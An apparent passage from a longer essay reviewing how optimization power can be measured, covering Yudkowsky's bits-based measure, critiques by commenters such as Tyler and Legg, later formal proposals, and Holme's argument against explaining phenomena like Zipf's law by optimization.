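Tim Tyler, who had argued that stars optimize, also criticized the measure early on. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's *Optimization*, he objected that if you ignore the number of trials, the time and the resources, the "best" algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. A program that checks every possibility is sure to find the top-ranked one, and so gets the highest score even if it takes longer than the age of the universe. Tyler thought the measure should be called a "factor" instead of a "power", and wanted to count trials and how many had to happen one after another.

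Yudkowsky distinguishes power, the ability to shape the world, from intelligence, which is power divided by the resources used. Someone who loses their limbs becomes less powerful, but if they can still get what they want, they must be very intelligent. By the same reasoning, he calls evolution stupid by human standards because it uses an ecosystem of millions of species and vastly more time and material than engineers do, even though people can't yet build a butterfly.

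This reply works, but it doesn't specify which resource to divide by. In the comparison above, the repeated process gains about 25,000 times as many bits per candidate as the single choice, but only a twentieth as many per day. Richard Kennaway raised a related problem in a 2012 discussion, MinibearRex's *Seq Rerun: Measuring Optimization Power*. He asked whether the measure should be in bits per second. He then pointed out that such a measure would rise with clock speed, though running a desk calculator a billion times faster would not make it intelligent.

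Tyler also complained that the score depends on the size of the search space, even when the size makes no difference to the task. If you want the shortest program that prints the human genome, it probably doesn't matter whether you allow programs of up to one gigabyte or up to ten. But if every program is equally likely in the baseline, the larger limit adds about 72 billion bits to the score of the same answer. Phil Goetz, another commenter, gave the example of finding the point closest to zero, which he argued gets no harder however many dimensions you add to the space.

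Yudkowsky replied that the baseline needn't weight every possibility equally. Someone looking for lost keys starts with the most likely places, and a measure could give those places more weight. It could also give shorter programs much more weight, so that allowing very long ones would hardly change the score.

Dingle and Hutter (2026) give a reason to take this idea seriously. They argue that, under certain circumstances, the best solutions to optimization problems are more likely to be simple, meaning that a short program can describe them, and that favouring simple candidates may be an effective way to search. If so, a baseline that treats all candidates equally can make good solutions look more improbable than they should.

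A baseline that favours simple outcomes would also reduce a star's largest score from 10^59 bits to perhaps a few thousand at most. A short program can place 10^57 particles close together on a grid, so this baseline gives a dense ball a much higher probability than a baseline that scatters the particles independently. Nobody knows a comparably short program for a working bacterial genome. But the star's low score depends on the choice of baseline, so it can't prove that gravity doesn't optimize.

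Shane Legg, an AI researcher who worked on definitions of machine intelligence, objected that measuring optimization in bits leaves out the shape of the landscape. A tiny target in a huge space is easy to find if the ground slopes smoothly towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the slopes are misleading. For example, the figure for Dawkins's phrase is 133 bits whether or not partly correct phrases score higher than completely wrong ones, but the search is hopeless if they don't.

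Yudkowsky answered, much as he later answered Toby Ord, that how hard a problem feels is a separate matter. A far more intelligent programmer might find writing Deep Blue as easy as we find adding numbers, but Deep Blue would still play just as well. He would compare Deep Blue with Kasparov, and its programmers with natural selection. He also pointed out that different searchers face different landscapes, because two solutions close together for a human designer may be far apart for mutating DNA.

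Legg objected that a very simple algorithm on modest hardware can get a massive score on an easy problem, although it is clearly not a powerful mind. He thought you could deny this only if you believed strongly in the "no free lunch" theorems, which say that no search method is better than another when averaged over all possible problems.

Legg is right, and this matters because Yudkowsky had proposed the measure to quantify the power of a mind or a mindlike process. Bits still measure how improbable a result was, but not how capable the process that reached it would be on a rougher landscape.

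### Formal measures since 2008

Yudkowsky's measure uses only a ranking of outcomes, so it ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and are worth 0, 3 and 4. A process that always produces the middle outcome scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. A process that is equally likely to produce the worst or the best scores 0.79 bits on average, although its outcomes are worth an average of 2 rather than 3.

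*Towards Measures of Optimisation* discusses two ways to take these values into account. One is to ask what share of the default expected value comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. Since the values have no natural zero, the proposal measures them from the worst outcome. In the example, reaching the best outcome scores log₂(7/4), or 0.81 bits. Adding a fourth outcome that is worth −1,000 and can never happen raises the score to 1.58 bits. The review says that such an outcome could make the score as low as you like, but under this formula the score moves towards Yudkowsky's. The proposal fails either way, because an impossible outcome shouldn't affect the score.

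The other proposal uses a result by John Wentworth, who showed that maximizing expected value is equivalent to minimizing the description length of outcomes, in a code that gives better outcomes shorter descriptions. If each extra unit of value shortens the description by one bit, then a score in bits is simply a measure of value. Doubling every value would double the score without changing which choice is best.

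A sequel in August 2023 stated formally what a good measure should do. It compares the probabilities of outcomes by default with their probabilities after some action, and asks for six properties:

- Small changes in the probabilities or values cause only small changes in the score.
- Multiplying every value by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
- Adding the same number to every value doesn't change it either.
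- The score is zero if expected value stays the same.
- An action with a higher expected value gets a higher score.
- If you choose between two actions at random, the score is the average of their scores, weighted by how likely you are to choose each.

A measure can have all six properties, but the sequel proves that it must then be expected value in different units. One such measure is

(expected value after the action − expected value by default)/(value of the best outcome − value of the worst)

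In the example, the certain middle outcome scores 1/6 and the gamble scores −1/12. The averaging property makes the score an average over outcomes, and the property before it makes the score rank all gambles in the same order as expected value. By a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, two averages that rank all gambles the same way can differ only in scale and zero point.

The conflict comes from a seventh, informal requirement that the measure be interesting and not simply repeat expected value. Because that requirement isn't precise, the sequel calls its result moderately strong evidence against finding a measure that meets all seven.

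The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up the averaging property. His score is the smallest change to the default probabilities that would give an expected value at least as high as the action does. An action that changes the world greatly without improving it therefore scores zero. But under the sequel's formula, guaranteeing the best outcome gets an infinite score, even if that outcome was already 99% likely. If we measured the change in the opposite direction, the score would be log₂(1/p), where p is the outcome's default probability, the same as Yudkowsky's.

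These requirements suit agents better than they suit stars or bacteria. In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair argued that optimization needs only an ordering, and that agents need numerical values because they have to choose between uncertain outcomes. Natural selection does have numerical values, since we can count offspring, but it doesn't compare uncertain outcomes in advance.

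All of these measures compare only the probabilities before and after a process, not how it reaches its result, so they can't distinguish a single choice from a thousand rounds of selection. The sequel suggests studying sequences of optimization events next but doesn't develop the idea.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimizer by how the probabilities of outcomes change as a number k, the optimizing power, increases, rather than by measuring optimization in bits. The paper studies AI systems that pursue an imperfect version of human values, but its definition is more general. When k is zero, the probabilities don't change. As k rises, expected value never falls. As k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to outcomes close to the best, and expected value approaches the highest possible value. These last two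 conditions are equivalent if the values have upper and lower limits.

In one of their examples, the probability of each outcome is proportional to

p × e^(kg)

where p is its starting probability and g is its value. Selection among types that copy themselves perfectly follows the same formula, if k is the number of generations and g is the natural logarithm of how many offspring each type leaves. The same mathematics describes how binders take over a pool of RNA within a few rounds.

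The number k doesn't provide a common scale, though. Another of their optimizers jumps straight to the best outcome as soon as k is above zero, so the same k can represent very different strengths of optimization. The definition also assumes that every outcome has some chance from the start, which isn't true of a pool of RNA with perfect copying.

### When calling something optimization adds nothing

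A better measure wouldn't help if the process had a simpler explanation. In *The eureka fallacy of optimization* (2025), Petter Holme argues that people find explanations by optimization unusually satisfying and so accept them too easily. He wants anyone who offers such an explanation to show that optimization is happening, instead of assuming it to explain the facts.

Holme's main example is Zipf's law, the pattern in which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word in a text appears about half as often as the most common. In 1949 the linguist George Zipf explained such patterns by saying that people try to communicate with as little effort as possible, and Benoit Mandelbrot later turned the idea into equations. But in 1955 Herbert Simon produced similar distributions with a model of random growth that involved no purpose. Holme accepts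 that language saves some effort, since common words tend to be shorter, but he thinks this tendency is too weak to account for such a regular pattern.

Holme's criticism applies best to the ball, the collapsing core and the black hole. Physicists can explain them with forces, pressure and heat loss, and calling them optimization processes doesn't improve the predictions. The criticism also applies to the claim that stars maximize entropy production. Holme accepts the principle of least action as another way to write Newton's laws, but he objects to calling something a principle when it holds only in some cases. He says that when such a principle fails, its believers claim that it only gives a general direction.

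Comparing a steadily burning star to a thermostat is helpful because it draws attention to the feedback, though the physics of hot gas already explains that feedback. The case for minerals is weaker because their rising score doesn't show that anything was selecting them.

The criticism doesn't fit Lenski's bacteria nearly as well, because the competitions against thawed ancestors and the similar mutations in different lines are the kind of evidence he asks for. Researchers also couldn't realistically predict the bacteria's future by following every molecule in hundreds of millions of cells, but a simple fitness curve did predict that the lines would keep improving.

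Smolin's universes fail Holme's test for a different reason. Selection among universes would explain the values of the constants, which physicists can't yet derive, but the explanation assumes that this selection occurs, which would itself need to be demonstrated.
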